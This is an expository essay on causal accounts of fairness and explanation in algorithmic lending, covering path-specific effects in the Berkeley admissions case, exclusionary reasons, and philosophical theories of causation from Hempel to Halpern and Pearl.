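The standard illustration of a ban on a path comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give the university-wide figures: Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel and colleagues showed in 1975 that the gap disappeared once they compared men and women within departments. Statistics textbooks often reproduce the data for the six largest departments:

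| Department | Men who applied | Men accepted | Women who applied | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Departments A and B accepted most of their applicants. About half of the men applied there, and only 7% of the women did.

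Pearl's graph of the case has two paths, sex → admission and sex → department → admission. To estimate the natural direct effect, we keep the departments that one sex chose and apply the other sex's acceptance rates. If the departments had accepted women at the men's rates, 555 women would have got in, compared with the actual 557. If they had accepted men at the women's rates, 1,389 men would have got in, compared with the actual 1,198. Most of the difference for men comes from department A. The size of the direct effect depends on whose choices we hold fixed, but neither calculation shows an effect against women.

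Both calculations assume that no other variable influences both the choice of department and the decision. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reproduce a fuller graph of Pearl's that adds one such variable, the applicant's aptitude, which nobody recorded. If the few women who applied to department A were unusually strong applicants, the department could have been biased against them even though it accepted 82% of them.

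Even with the graph and the numbers settled, the verdict depends on which path the rule bans. Counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that an applicant with features x and attribute a would have had the same chance of each score with attribute a′ instead:

P(S_a = s | x, a) = P(S_a′ = s | x, a)

In its basic form, the rule bans every causal path from the attribute to the decision, because everything downstream of the attribute may change in the imagined case. Berkeley would fail it, because some women would have chosen a department that was easier to get into had they been men. If we count department as a resolving variable, the rule bans only the direct path, and these figures contain little evidence of a violation. But if the university had steered women away from department A, the path through department would be part of the women's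 complaint, and counting department as resolving would excuse it.

### Banning a path but not a variable

A lender can face the same problem with a single field. Suppose the application form shows gaps in employment. Layoffs cause some of these gaps, and the lender may reasonably count them as a sign of unstable work. Parental leave causes others, mostly for women, and the lender has decided that these must not count. The rule therefore allows one path and bans the other:

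layoff → gap → score (allowed)

sex → parental leave → gap → score (banned)

A path-specific effect isolates the second one. Let M be income, which the lender accepts as a resolving variable, and G the employment gap. For an applicant of sex a, the effect along the banned path is

S(a, M(a), G(a′)) − S(a, M(a), G(a))

The applicant keeps their own sex and income but has the employment gap they would have had as the other sex. The rule requires the difference to be zero.

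Deleting the field would satisfy the rule but also remove the evidence about layoffs. If the model receives only the length of each gap, it can't treat the two kinds of gap differently. It would need the reason for each gap as an input, but a form that mentions maternity leave also reveals the applicant's sex. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that judging every path is more comprehensive, but call it tedious in practice and use resolving variables and proxies as a simpler substitute.

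All of this requires a causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based on records alone can determine, in general, whether even the most accurate predictor is free of unresolved discrimination, meaning influence from group membership along a path without a resolving variable. They construct two populations with identical statistics, where group membership affects the best score only through a resolving variable in one and bypasses that variable in the other.

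Language models make mistakes about this kind of path when they draw the graph. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to draw causal graphs of Alzheimer's disease from the names and descriptions of eleven variables. In the reference graph, sex affects the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. The researchers used each graph to estimate whether sex raised the score, lowered it or had no clear effect, and the answer differed from the reference graph's in 12 of 15 runs. Their own prompting method drew the most accurate graphs overall, but all five of its runs gave the wrong answer, mostly because they left out any arrow from sex. Nagesh and colleagues call the test exploratory, and it covers only one path and one dated model. But the mismatch has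 a general cause, because a measure of overall accuracy counts every arrow equally, while a fairness rule may depend on just one.

### Reasons not to act on a reason

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes a kind of reason that fits rules requiring a lender to ignore evidence that would improve its forecasts. Ordinary, first-order reasons count for or against an action. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. A private school would be so expensive that Colin could not leave his job to write a book. That is a real reason against the school, but his promise is a reason not to act on it.

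If the law excludes sex as a reason for a lending decision, how well sex predicts default is irrelevant. This differs from sex being outweighed by other reasons. If fairness were only a strong reason against using sex, a strong enough correlation between sex and default would outweigh it, and a lender could defend using sex by showing how well it predicts default. Under the exclusion, the officer may believe that the correlation exists and even publish a paper about it, but may not use it to decide on a loan.

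Ruling out a piece of evidence also doesn't determine the decision. An officer who rejects a woman because of her debts has obeyed the rule, even if her sex would have supported the same decision. So a list of rejected applicants isn't enough to show that anyone broke the rule.

Evidence can also be predictive but ruled out because it came too late. When a lender tests a model on old files, a collections letter in a file is strong evidence of default, but the instruction to forecast as of the application date is a reason not to use it. The ground for exclusion is different here, because using the letter would wrong no one but would defeat the purpose of the test.

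Raz's account covers the normative part of an inadmissibility rule: what the rule excludes, on what grounds and with whose authority. No experiment on the model can settle these questions. Once someone has settled them, an auditor can test whether any banned path leads from the evidence to the score, without deciding whether a language model acts for reasons.

A model can break a causal ban without anyone acting on an excluded reason. For example, its score might shift with the number of letters in an applicant's name because of a quirk in text processing. That breaks a causal ban on names, although nobody treated the name as a reason. The reverse can also happen. A manager might choose a heavy penalty for part-time work because it keeps women out. If the lender's rule counts working hours as a resolving variable, the model has no banned path, but the manager acted on an excluded reason when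 designing it.

### Whether anyone can change only a person's sex or race

All of these path calculations involve hypothetically setting a person's sex or race while other things stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this makes no sense for social categories. They dispute modularity, the do-operator's assumption that the rest of the graph stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causing something from constituting it, which means being part of what makes it what it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, and belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is. A modular graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" implies that if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, being Catholic would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that absurd, and they think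 the Berkeley graph makes the same mistake. In their view, part of what sex means as a social status is that more men than women apply to study mathematics. If so, the question of how departments would treat women in a world where both sexes applied equally is about a different category, and the answer may not tell us whether departments discriminate in our world.

They also argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social pattern surrounding it. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection isn't wrong in the same way, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If they are right, an analysis that strips away the social pattern to isolate "sex on its own" also removes the reason for measuring the effect.

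One reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study interventions on perceptions of a trait instead of on the trait itself. Such an intervention happens at a specific time, such as when an employer first forms a belief about an applicant's race. The applicant's education and work history already exist by then, so nobody has to imagine a different life for the applicant.

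Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, keeps the idea but objects to using perceived race as the variable. In one experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that were stereotypically black or white, and found a difference in how often employers called back. The experimenters changed the name, which is a signal of race, and didn't need to know how many people read each résumé or what those readers thought. Perceived race also can't replace race everywhere in a causal graph, because an employer's belief today did not cause the applicant's existing qualifications. Random assignment breaks the usual link between names and race, but the employer doesn't know that, just as the loan model has no information that an auditor edited a phone number.

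Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving race may change how people perceive everything else. They imagine an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches and shows people a woman waving a small stick and mumbling. If she wears a pointed hat, the audience sees a witch casting a spell. Otherwise they see a lady talking to herself. Her movements are the same, but it isn't clear that the audience has seen the same act. They also cite psychological research in which people tended to see a push as violent when a black person did it and were less likely to see it as aggressive when a white person did. A researcher who wants to hold "everything else" equal must therefore decide which of these beliefs are part of perceiving race and which are separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this decision needs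 a theory of what race is and another of what fair treatment requires, though they do not reject experiments on discrimination.

For the loan model, the reply is right on a narrow point. An auditor can easily produce two forms that differ only in the applicant's recorded sex, and can check whether their scores differ without a theory of sex. Interpreting a difference is harder, because the same words can be evidence of different things on the two forms. The model may take a one-year gap in employment for parental leave if the applicant is recorded as a woman, and for a layoff if the applicant is recorded as a man. If the man then gets the worse score, the model has used sex to interpret the gap, which may have brought it closer to the lender's rule that leave must not count. Whether that is a violation depends on whether the lender banned every influence of sex or only the influence through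 parental leave, and the auditor needs to know which before running the test.

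## Philosophical accounts of causal explanation

A lender that turns down an applicant may explain that "income influenced the refusal". Philosophers disagree about what such a claim means, and so about what would show it to be false.

To compare their accounts, suppose that the loan model's scores follow a simple equation for incomes up to $100,000:

S = 0.50 − 0.005 × I + 0.50 × D

Here I is annual income in thousands of dollars, and D is 1 if the applicant defaulted on an earlier loan and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses every application that scores above 0.30. An applicant with no past default therefore needs an income of at least $40,000. The lender refuses an applicant with a past default at any income in this range.

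### General claims and single cases

"Income influences refusals" is a claim about a kind of decision, while "this applicant's income caused this refusal" is about one event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) calls the first "type causality" and the second "actual causality". For example, "smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of type causality, while the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year is one of actual causality.

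A causal graph describes general causal relationships, but an applicant usually wants to know about a single decision, and the graph does not show what caused it. Under the equation above, income influences refusals. But if the lender refuses someone who earns $90,000 and has a past default, it would be odd to blame the income.

### Hempel: explanation by laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential statement is Carl Hempel's. On this model, an explanation is a valid deductive argument that needs at least one law of nature among its premises. It shows that the event was to be expected. For the loan, the argument would be:

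1. The lender refuses every applicant who earns less than $40,000.
2. This applicant earns $20,000.
3. Therefore the lender refused this applicant.

On this account, "Income influenced the refusal" means that there is a sound argument of this kind. An approved applicant with an income of $20,000 would refute it, and so would a payslip showing that the refused applicant earns $70,000.

A lender's policy is hardly a law of nature, and it is difficult to say what separates laws from regularities that just happen to hold. One idea is that laws also support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Hempel agreed that they do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, he found such counterfactuals too problematic to use in defining the difference.

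The best-known objection to the model concerns a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can use the laws of optics to derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The loan case has the same problem. Among applicants with no past default, the lender refuses exactly those who earn less than $40,000, so we can derive an applicant's low income from a refusal, even though the refusal did not cause the low income.

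A barometer poses a similar problem for the model. If a storm followed every sharp drop in the reading, we could derive the storm from the drop, even though falling air pressure causes both.

Wesley Salmon added the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. If we assume that nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant, we can validly deduce that he will not, but the pills have nothing to do with it. We could use the same method to explain a loan refusal by the weekday. The lender refuses every applicant who earns less than $40,000 and applies on a Monday, so we can deduce that it will refuse any applicant who meets both conditions, even though the weekday is irrelevant.

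### Salmon: relevance, then processes

Hempel treated explanations as arguments. Salmon instead proposed a statistical-relevance model, which uses objective probabilities. A factor C is relevant to an event E within a group A if

P(E | A, C) ≠ P(E | A)

This rules out the pills, because a man's probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not he takes them. It also rules out the weekday, because the lender refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, whatever the day.

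Salmon handled the barometer with a condition called screening off. B screens off X from Y if X makes no further difference to the probability of Y once we know B:

P(Y | X, B) = P(Y | B)

In the earlier table of 1,000 applicants, unstable work screens off the prepaid phone from default, because applicants with unstable work default at the same rate with or without the phone. "Income influenced the refusal" would therefore mean that refusal rates differ by income and that no other factor screens income off. An auditor could refute this claim by finding such a factor. For example, if the model used only the applicant's employer, refusal rates would not vary with income among people at the same company.

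But screening off does not show the direction of causation, which is why three different causal graphs could fit the phone data. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) argues more generally that theories defining causation by probabilities cannot satisfactorily explain why causal inference succeeds.

Salmon gave up the view that statistical relevance is enough for an explanation. He came to think that we typically explain something by first collecting the relevance relations and then tracing the physical processes behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a simple theory of this type, in which a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process in space and time that transfers energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity, as when one billiard ball hits another.

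For the loan, such a process would have to run from the income entry to the refusal. The claim about income would be false if the lender's software dropped the income field before the form reached the model. But the weekday reaches the model through the same cables as the income, so a physical connection is not enough to make a field relevant. A physical connection may not be necessary either, because if an applicant leaves the income field blank and the lender refuses for that reason, no energy passes from the missing number to the refusal. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a gardener whose failure to water a plant kills it.

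### Lewis: what would have happened otherwise

David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his definition of causal dependence: when two events c and e both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c.

Lewis assesses such counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds. The counterfactual is true if some world with neither c nor e is more like the actual world than any world with e but without c. To apply this test, we keep the past as it was, imagine a small "miracle" that removes c, and then let events unfold under the actual laws. For an applicant with an income of $20,000 and no past default, changing the income to $60,000 lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.20, and the lender approves. So the refusal depends on the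 income. Evidence that the lender would also have refused at $60,000 would refute this claim.

Keeping the past fixed rules out what Lewis calls backtracking, such as reasoning that a higher income would have required a steadier career, which would have prevented an earlier default. The same restriction solves the barometer problem, because the air pressure would have fallen even if something had stopped the needle.

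An event can also have a cause without depending on it. Suppose the lender checks income first, closes the file if the income is too low, and otherwise checks the credit history. An applicant fails the income check but would also have failed the credit check because of a past default. The low income caused the refusal, but the refusal doesn't depend on it, because the applicant would have been refused anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. Lewis handles it by defining causation in terms of chains of dependence. Once the file closes, a rejection message goes to the lender's letter system. The message depends on the low income, and the refusal depends on the message, because the credit check can no longer run. No such chain connects the past default to the refusal.

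Defining causation through chains makes it transitive, which can have counterintuitive results. Suppose a low income leads an applicant to find a guarantor, and the guarantor's signature leads the lender to approve the loan. By Lewis's definition, the low income caused the approval. In a standard example with the same structure, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking lets the hiker walk on. Lewis accepted that the boulder is a cause of the hiker's walking on. He thought people resist this only because they confuse what happened in this case with what boulders generally do.

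Chains also fail when the effect itself stops the backup cause. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have shattered the bottle. In 2000 Lewis proposed that one event causes another if changes to the first affect whether, when or how the second happens. Changing Suzy's throw slightly would have changed how the bottle broke, whereas changing Billy's slightly would have made no difference. But this definition counts too many things as causes. If a long employer name delayed the loan model's refusal by a millisecond, the name would count as a cause of the refusal.

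### Woodward: what would happen under an intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation must answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. We can derive the field from this formula, as Hempel required. We can also use it to work out what the field would be if the wire carried more charge or if we measured further away, and to see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

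We can use the equation for the loan score to answer questions of the same kind. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and no past default scores 0.40. The score would be 0.20 if the form listed an income of $60,000, and 0.90 if it listed the original income and a past default. The weekday isn't in the equation, so it doesn't explain the score. Similarly, a man's birth control pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

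Not every way of imagining a difference will do. Woodward requires that an intervention bring about the change. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. In the encyclopedia's version of his definition, a process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
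3. No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for any on the path from I through X to Y.

Let X be the income on the form and Y the lender's decision. An auditor who raises the income but also attaches a note asking for a generous review violates the second condition. The placebo effect causes a similar problem in medical trials when patients recover because they received a treatment, not because of the drug in it. An auditor who raises incomes only on forms with clean credit histories violates the third condition, because credit history then affects both the edit and the decision. An edit that also removes a past default from the form violates both the second and fourth conditions.

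In 1997 Woodward also required that the intervention I not be correlated with other causes of Y, whatever the reason for the correlation, because he thinks that some correlations have no causal explanation. This requirement matters in small experiments, where chance correlations are common. Even if a coin flip decides which forms get a higher income, those forms may happen to have cleaner credit histories.

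Woodward's conditions for an intervention depend on how the change comes about and don't require a human agent, so a natural event can be an intervention. Peter Menzies and Huw Price had earlier defined a cause as an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect. But an experimenter could check the air pressure and freely choose to set a barometer to match, and the readings would still predict storms without causing them. Woodward also doesn't require an intervention to be physically possible. He thinks that the moon's gravity causes the tides even if nothing could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides in other ways, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if something did.

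Woodward uses interventions to define two kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y or its probability. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set at some value. In Hesslow's example, where the contraceptive pill affects thrombosis in two ways that cancel out, the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause.

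In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner points out that the definition of a direct cause can be read in several ways, which give different results when an intervention is impossible. Suppose a graph includes both annual income and monthly income, which is one twelfth of it by definition. Nobody can change one while holding the other fixed. On the most permissive reading, this alone makes annual income a direct cause of everything else in the graph. On the reading that Baumgartner thinks Woodward intended in 2003, it makes annual income a direct cause of nothing. Woodward suggested in 2008 that such claims have no clear meaning. An auditor can avoid the problem by leaving out one of the two variables.

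#### Invariance

An explanation also needs a generalisation that continues to hold when someone intervenes, a property Woodward calls invariance. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. The loan equation is invariant for incomes up to $100,000 but must fail above that, because it would give applicants with no past default a negative score.

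A lender's policy that holds only within a certain range can still explain scores within that range, whether or not it counts as a law. Woodward thinks physical laws also break down in extreme conditions, so the policy differs from them only in degree. He adds that explanations are deeper when they rest on relationships that hold under a wider range of interventions.

Invariance can also decide between equations that fit the same data. Suppose that another lender's scores depend on income X and on the limit of the applicant's credit card M, which itself depends on income:

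M = aX + U

S = bX + cM + V

Substituting the equation for M into the equation for S gives

S = (b + ac)X + (cU + V)

The new equation fits the records as well as the old one. But it omits M, so as a causal claim it implies that raising someone's card limit would not change the score, while the original implies that the score would change by c for each unit increase in the limit. If card companies began to set limits differently, the coefficient a would change, and so would the combined coefficient b + ac, even though the scoring had not. Woodward prefers equations whose coefficients can change one at a time, because each coefficient then represents a separate mechanism.

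#### The charge of circularity

Woodward's account can be criticised as circular, because it defines causes by interventions, which are themselves causes, and its conditions for an intervention refer to other causes as well. He concedes that his theory cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. But he argues that the circle is harmless, because we can know whether something is an intervention on X without knowing whether X causes Y. An auditor must know that the edit changed the income and left the credit history alone, but need not know whether income affects the decision. Under the second condition, the intervention I may affect Y only through X, but it need not affect Y at all.

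The theory is also substantive, because some of its consequences conflict with rival theories. For example, it implies that the gardener's failure to water the plant is a cause of its death, because watering it would have saved it. This is incompatible with a theory based on the transfer of energy.

This reply should satisfy an auditor, who already has some causal knowledge and wants more, but it offers less to a philosopher who hopes to explain causation without presupposing it. Lewis attempted that harder task, and critics dispute whether his way of comparing possible worlds succeeds.

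### Strevens: removing what made no difference

Michael Strevens's 2008 book *Depth* combines parts of the earlier theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes his method. We start with a full account of the physical influences on an event, from which the event follows logically. We then remove or weaken premises as long as the event still follows. The derivation must run from causes to effects, which rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow. If a rock breaks a window, its exact path affects how the glass shatters but not whether it does, so the explanation leaves out the exact path.

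For an applicant with an income of $20,000 and no past default, the refusal still follows if we delete the weekday from the premises and weaken "earns $20,000" to "earns less than $40,000". It no longer follows if we remove income altogether, so on this account income influenced the refusal, though the exact figure did not matter. To refute this claim, we would have to derive the refusal from its causes without any premise about income.

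The procedure could weaken an explanation too much. "The applicant has a low income or a past default" is weaker than "the applicant has a low income", but it still entails the refusal. Strevens rules out such combinations when the alternatives differ too much in their fundamental physics, as a rock and a sonic boom do. Critics doubt that physics provides a principled way to judge when alternatives are too different. This doubt is especially serious for the loan model, because the same hardware processes income and credit history in much the same way.

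### Craver: parts of a mechanism

Philosophers who think that explanations describe mechanisms would regard the loan equation as at best a partial explanation. A mechanism consists of parts whose organised interactions produce some behaviour. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how it works, and the equation likewise relates inputs to outputs without describing what happens in between. On this view, "Income influenced the refusal" means that parts of the system take in the income and pass its effect on to the decision, so the claim is false if no such parts exist.

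Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver calls a well-known model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it included a role for channels in the cell membrane without specifying how they open and close. Others reply that leaving out details can improve an explanation.

Craver also asks which parts belong to a mechanism, and he uses Woodward's interventions to answer. This is not an ordinary causal question, because a part does not cause the whole, just as a piston does not cause its engine. His criterion is mutual manipulability. A part is relevant if intervening on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs a rat's ability to navigate a maze, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. In the loan model's computer,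 cutting off the power stops the scoring, but entering a different income does not affect the power supply. The power supply is therefore a background condition and not part of the mechanism that handles income.

The criterion is hard to reconcile with Woodward's conditions. Changing what a whole system does requires changing what some of its parts do, so it is unclear how an intervention on the whole could be separate from an intervention on the parts. Baumgartner discusses a related problem about mental states and the brain states that realise them.

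### A refusal with two sufficient reasons

Now take an applicant who earns $20,000 and also has a past default. Suppose the lender considers both at once, so that neither check comes first. The table shows this applicant's score and the three alternatives:

| | Past default | No past default |
|---|---|---|
| Income $20,000 | 0.90, refused | 0.40, refused |
| Income $60,000 | 0.70, refused | 0.20, approved |

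The applicant is in the top left cell. Raising the income to $60,000 alone does not change the decision, and neither does removing the past default alone. The simple counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, therefore implies that neither the low income nor the default caused the refusal. But the application had no other problems, and the applicant would have got the loan if both had been changed.

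This is a case of overdetermination. Lewis's chains do not help, because neither process cuts off the other. He thought such cases were poor tests of a theory, since people have no clear judgements about them. But a lender that has to give reasons cannot easily set such cases aside.

The problem concerns only the decision. One edit lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70 and the other lowers it to 0.40, so both facts clearly influenced the score. The threshold hides these changes from anyone who sees only the refusal.

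#### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose that an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual situation, as long as it depends on it "under certain contingencies". The difficulty is to say which contingencies count. Halpern compares three versions of the definition. In each, setting the variables X to x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

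1. X = x and the event both actually happened.
2. There is a permitted contingency under which changing X would have prevented the event.
3. X is minimal, which means that no smaller set of variables meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ only in the second condition. The original 2001 version lets us set other variables, W, to values they did not actually have. As a safeguard, it requires the event to still happen when X has its actual value and W has its new values, even if we also reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

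Let L be 1 if the applicant's income is below $40,000, and let R be 1 if the lender refuses. The equation for the decision is

R = max(L, D)

and in this case L = D = R = 1. To test income, set D to 0. With L = 0 the lender approves, and with L = 1 it refuses, so the low income is a cause. By the same argument, the past default is a cause too.

Under this version, too many things can qualify as causes. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have either a low income or both a new address and a fraud alert. One applicant has a low income and a new address but no fraud alert. If we imagine a high income and a fraud alert, the decision depends on the address, so the new address is a cause of the refusal under the original definition. An example with this structure, about a prisoner and a loaded gun that nobody fires, led Halpern and Pearl to update the definition in 2005. In the updated version,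 the outcome must also occur when only some of the variables in W take their new values. The address fails this test because, if we change only the income, there is still no fraud alert and the lender approves.

Halpern's modified version is simpler, because it lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. For the applicant with two problems, changing L while holding D at 1 does not prevent the refusal, so low income alone is not a cause. Changing L and D together does prevent it, and no smaller change would. The cause is therefore the combination of low income and past default, and each of them is part of a cause.

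The distinction between a cause and part of a cause is useful here, though ordinary speech rarely makes it. Suppose a more lenient lender refuses only applicants with both problems. Under the original definition, each problem is a cause for both lenders. Under the modified definition, each problem is a cause for the lenient lender but only part of a cause for the strict one. This difference matches what a refused applicant has to fix, which is one problem for the lenient lender and both for the strict one.

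#### How the verdict depends on the graph

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether something counts as a cause depends on the model used to describe the situation, which they regard as a feature. In the refusal with two sufficient reasons, changing which variables the graph includes can change the verdict. Suppose the lender records one of three reason codes, "income only", "past default only" or "both", and we add these codes to the graph as variables that produce the refusal. We can then hold the first two at their actual value of "no". Raising the income switches off "both", so no code remains and there is no refusal. Under the modified definition, income is now a cause in its own right. Halpern defends a similar result in a case about a forest fire, arguing that including such variables means we care how the event came about.

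If the lender instead checks income first, and checks credit history only when income is high enough, the graph needs a variable for whether the credit check results in refusal. We hold this variable at "no" because that check never ran. All three versions then count the low income as a cause and the past default as neither a cause nor part of one. This agrees with Lewis's verdict on preemption.

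Extra variables can also produce odd results. Suppose a clerk sends an application to the north office, which refuses it, but the south office would have refused it too. If the graph has a variable for each office, we can hold "south office handles it" at "no" while imagining that the clerk had not sent the application north. Neither office would then refuse it, so the clerk's choice counts as a cause of the refusal under all three versions of the definition. Halpern discusses the original example, about a railway switch, and responds by giving less weight to abnormal contingencies, such as a train failing to take the track the switch is set to.

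There is still no settled definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual theories face a fundamental problem, because the strategy that handles overdetermination gives wrong results for switches. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful.

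What counts as an explanation also depends on the listener. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define an explanation as, roughly, a fact that the listener does not know for certain and that would be an actual cause if true. For a loan officer who has not seen the credit history, the past default could explain the refusal. The applicant already knows about the default and needs to learn how the lender uses it.

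### Where the verdicts differ

All of these accounts require more than a correlation. Suppose the lender refuses people with prepaid phones more often only because they tend to earn less. On Salmon's first account, income and credit history screen off the phone from the refusal. For Lewis, Woodward, Strevens, and Halpern and Pearl, the phone is not a cause because the refusal does not depend on it. Hempel's account excludes the phone only because some people with prepaid phones get loans. If none did, and the pattern counted as a law, the phone would explain the refusal on his account.

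The accounts disagree about the applicant with two problems, and also about the applicant who left the income field blank:

| Account | Did low income cause or explain the refusal, given a past default? | Can a blank income field cause or explain a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes, and so does the past default | Yes, if a law covers blank fields |
| Salmon, relevance | Not within this group, since each problem screens off the other | Yes, if it changes the probability |
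| Salmon, processes | Yes, if a process connects them | No |
| Lewis, 1973 | No dependence, but he sets the case aside | Yes, in his later view |
| Woodward | Yes in general, because income matters when there is no past default | Yes |
| Strevens | Yes, if one sufficient set of causes is enough | Depends on the theory of causal influence added to it |
| Craver | Depends on how the parts work | Yes, if filling it in would change the decision |
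| Halpern and Pearl, original | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern, modified | Only as part of a cause | Yes |

These differences have practical consequences. An applicant who reads "income influenced the refusal" may conclude that a higher income would have secured the loan. If the applicant has a past default, that conclusion is false, even though the sentence is true on several of these accounts. It would be more useful to write that approval requires both an income of at least $40,000 and no past default, because this tells the applicant what would have to change.

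## Whether a model's decision has a causal explanation

A lender can tell a refused applicant what would have changed the decision, but there are two objections to calling this a causal explanation. The first is that a trained model is a mathematical function, and mathematical facts do not have causes. The second is that a model's written explanation of its decision may give reasons that justify the decision rather than the causes that produced it.

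### The model as a mathematical function

If someone asks why 7 + 5 is 12, the answer does not mention any causes. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that explanations of a machine-learning model's outputs are also mathematical. His argument has five steps:

1. Training fits a function to data. It starts from inputs with known outcomes, and an algorithm looks for a function that maps one to the other with little error. The result is a mathematical object.
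2. People who want an explanation of the model's output want to understand this function, not the electronics that compute it.
3. A model is also software, and software is an abstract specification. The same program can run on many machines, so it is not identical to any of them.
4. Abstract objects do not have causes or effects.
5. Explanations of a model's output are therefore not, strictly speaking, causal.

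Buijsman accepts that events on a computer chip cause one another, but he thinks they belong to an implementation of the model, not to the model itself. The implementation and the model give the same answers only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly, which he takes to show that they are different things.

He still accepts that the output depends on the input. He and others, including Watson and Floridi, had earlier applied Woodward's causal framework to machine learning. He now removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that a change to a model's input can still meet them. Counterfactuals about mathematics are strange, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so he uses Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's theory, which compares impossible worlds as well as possible ones. In practice, the easiest way to find out what a model would do with a different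 input is to run it on that input.

Without causation, however, it is hard to say why explanations work in only one direction. The loan equation from the previous section lets us calculate the income from the score as easily as the score from the income. Yet only the income explains the score, just as a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Some philosophers reply that many inputs can produce the same output, so changing the output does not determine a change in the input. Buijsman doubts that this is enough, because software can calculate the nearest input that would give a desired output, and that input is unique once someone has defined "nearest".

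His own solution appeals to the order of execution. The machine reads the income before it computes the score, and overwriting the score does not change the income. He writes that we can rely here on the asymmetry of causation in concrete implementations.

### The function as a description of a running machine

If causation in the running machine gives the explanation its direction, it seems simpler to say that the explanation is about the running machine. The loan equation is then a structural equation whose variables are physical quantities in that machine. An equation can describe something that has causes, as the formula for the electric field around a charged wire does.

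A refusal is also an event, and its causes can lie outside the function. Suppose a clerk enters an income of $60,000 as $6,000. The score is 0.47 instead of 0.20, and the lender refuses. The applicant needs to know about the typing error, but an explanation of the function can only start from the figure the clerk entered. Or suppose the hardware fails and outputs 0.90 where the function's value is 0.20. The function cannot explain this refusal, because its value implies an approval. When the hardware's output differs from the function's value, the applicant needs an explanation of what the hardware did.

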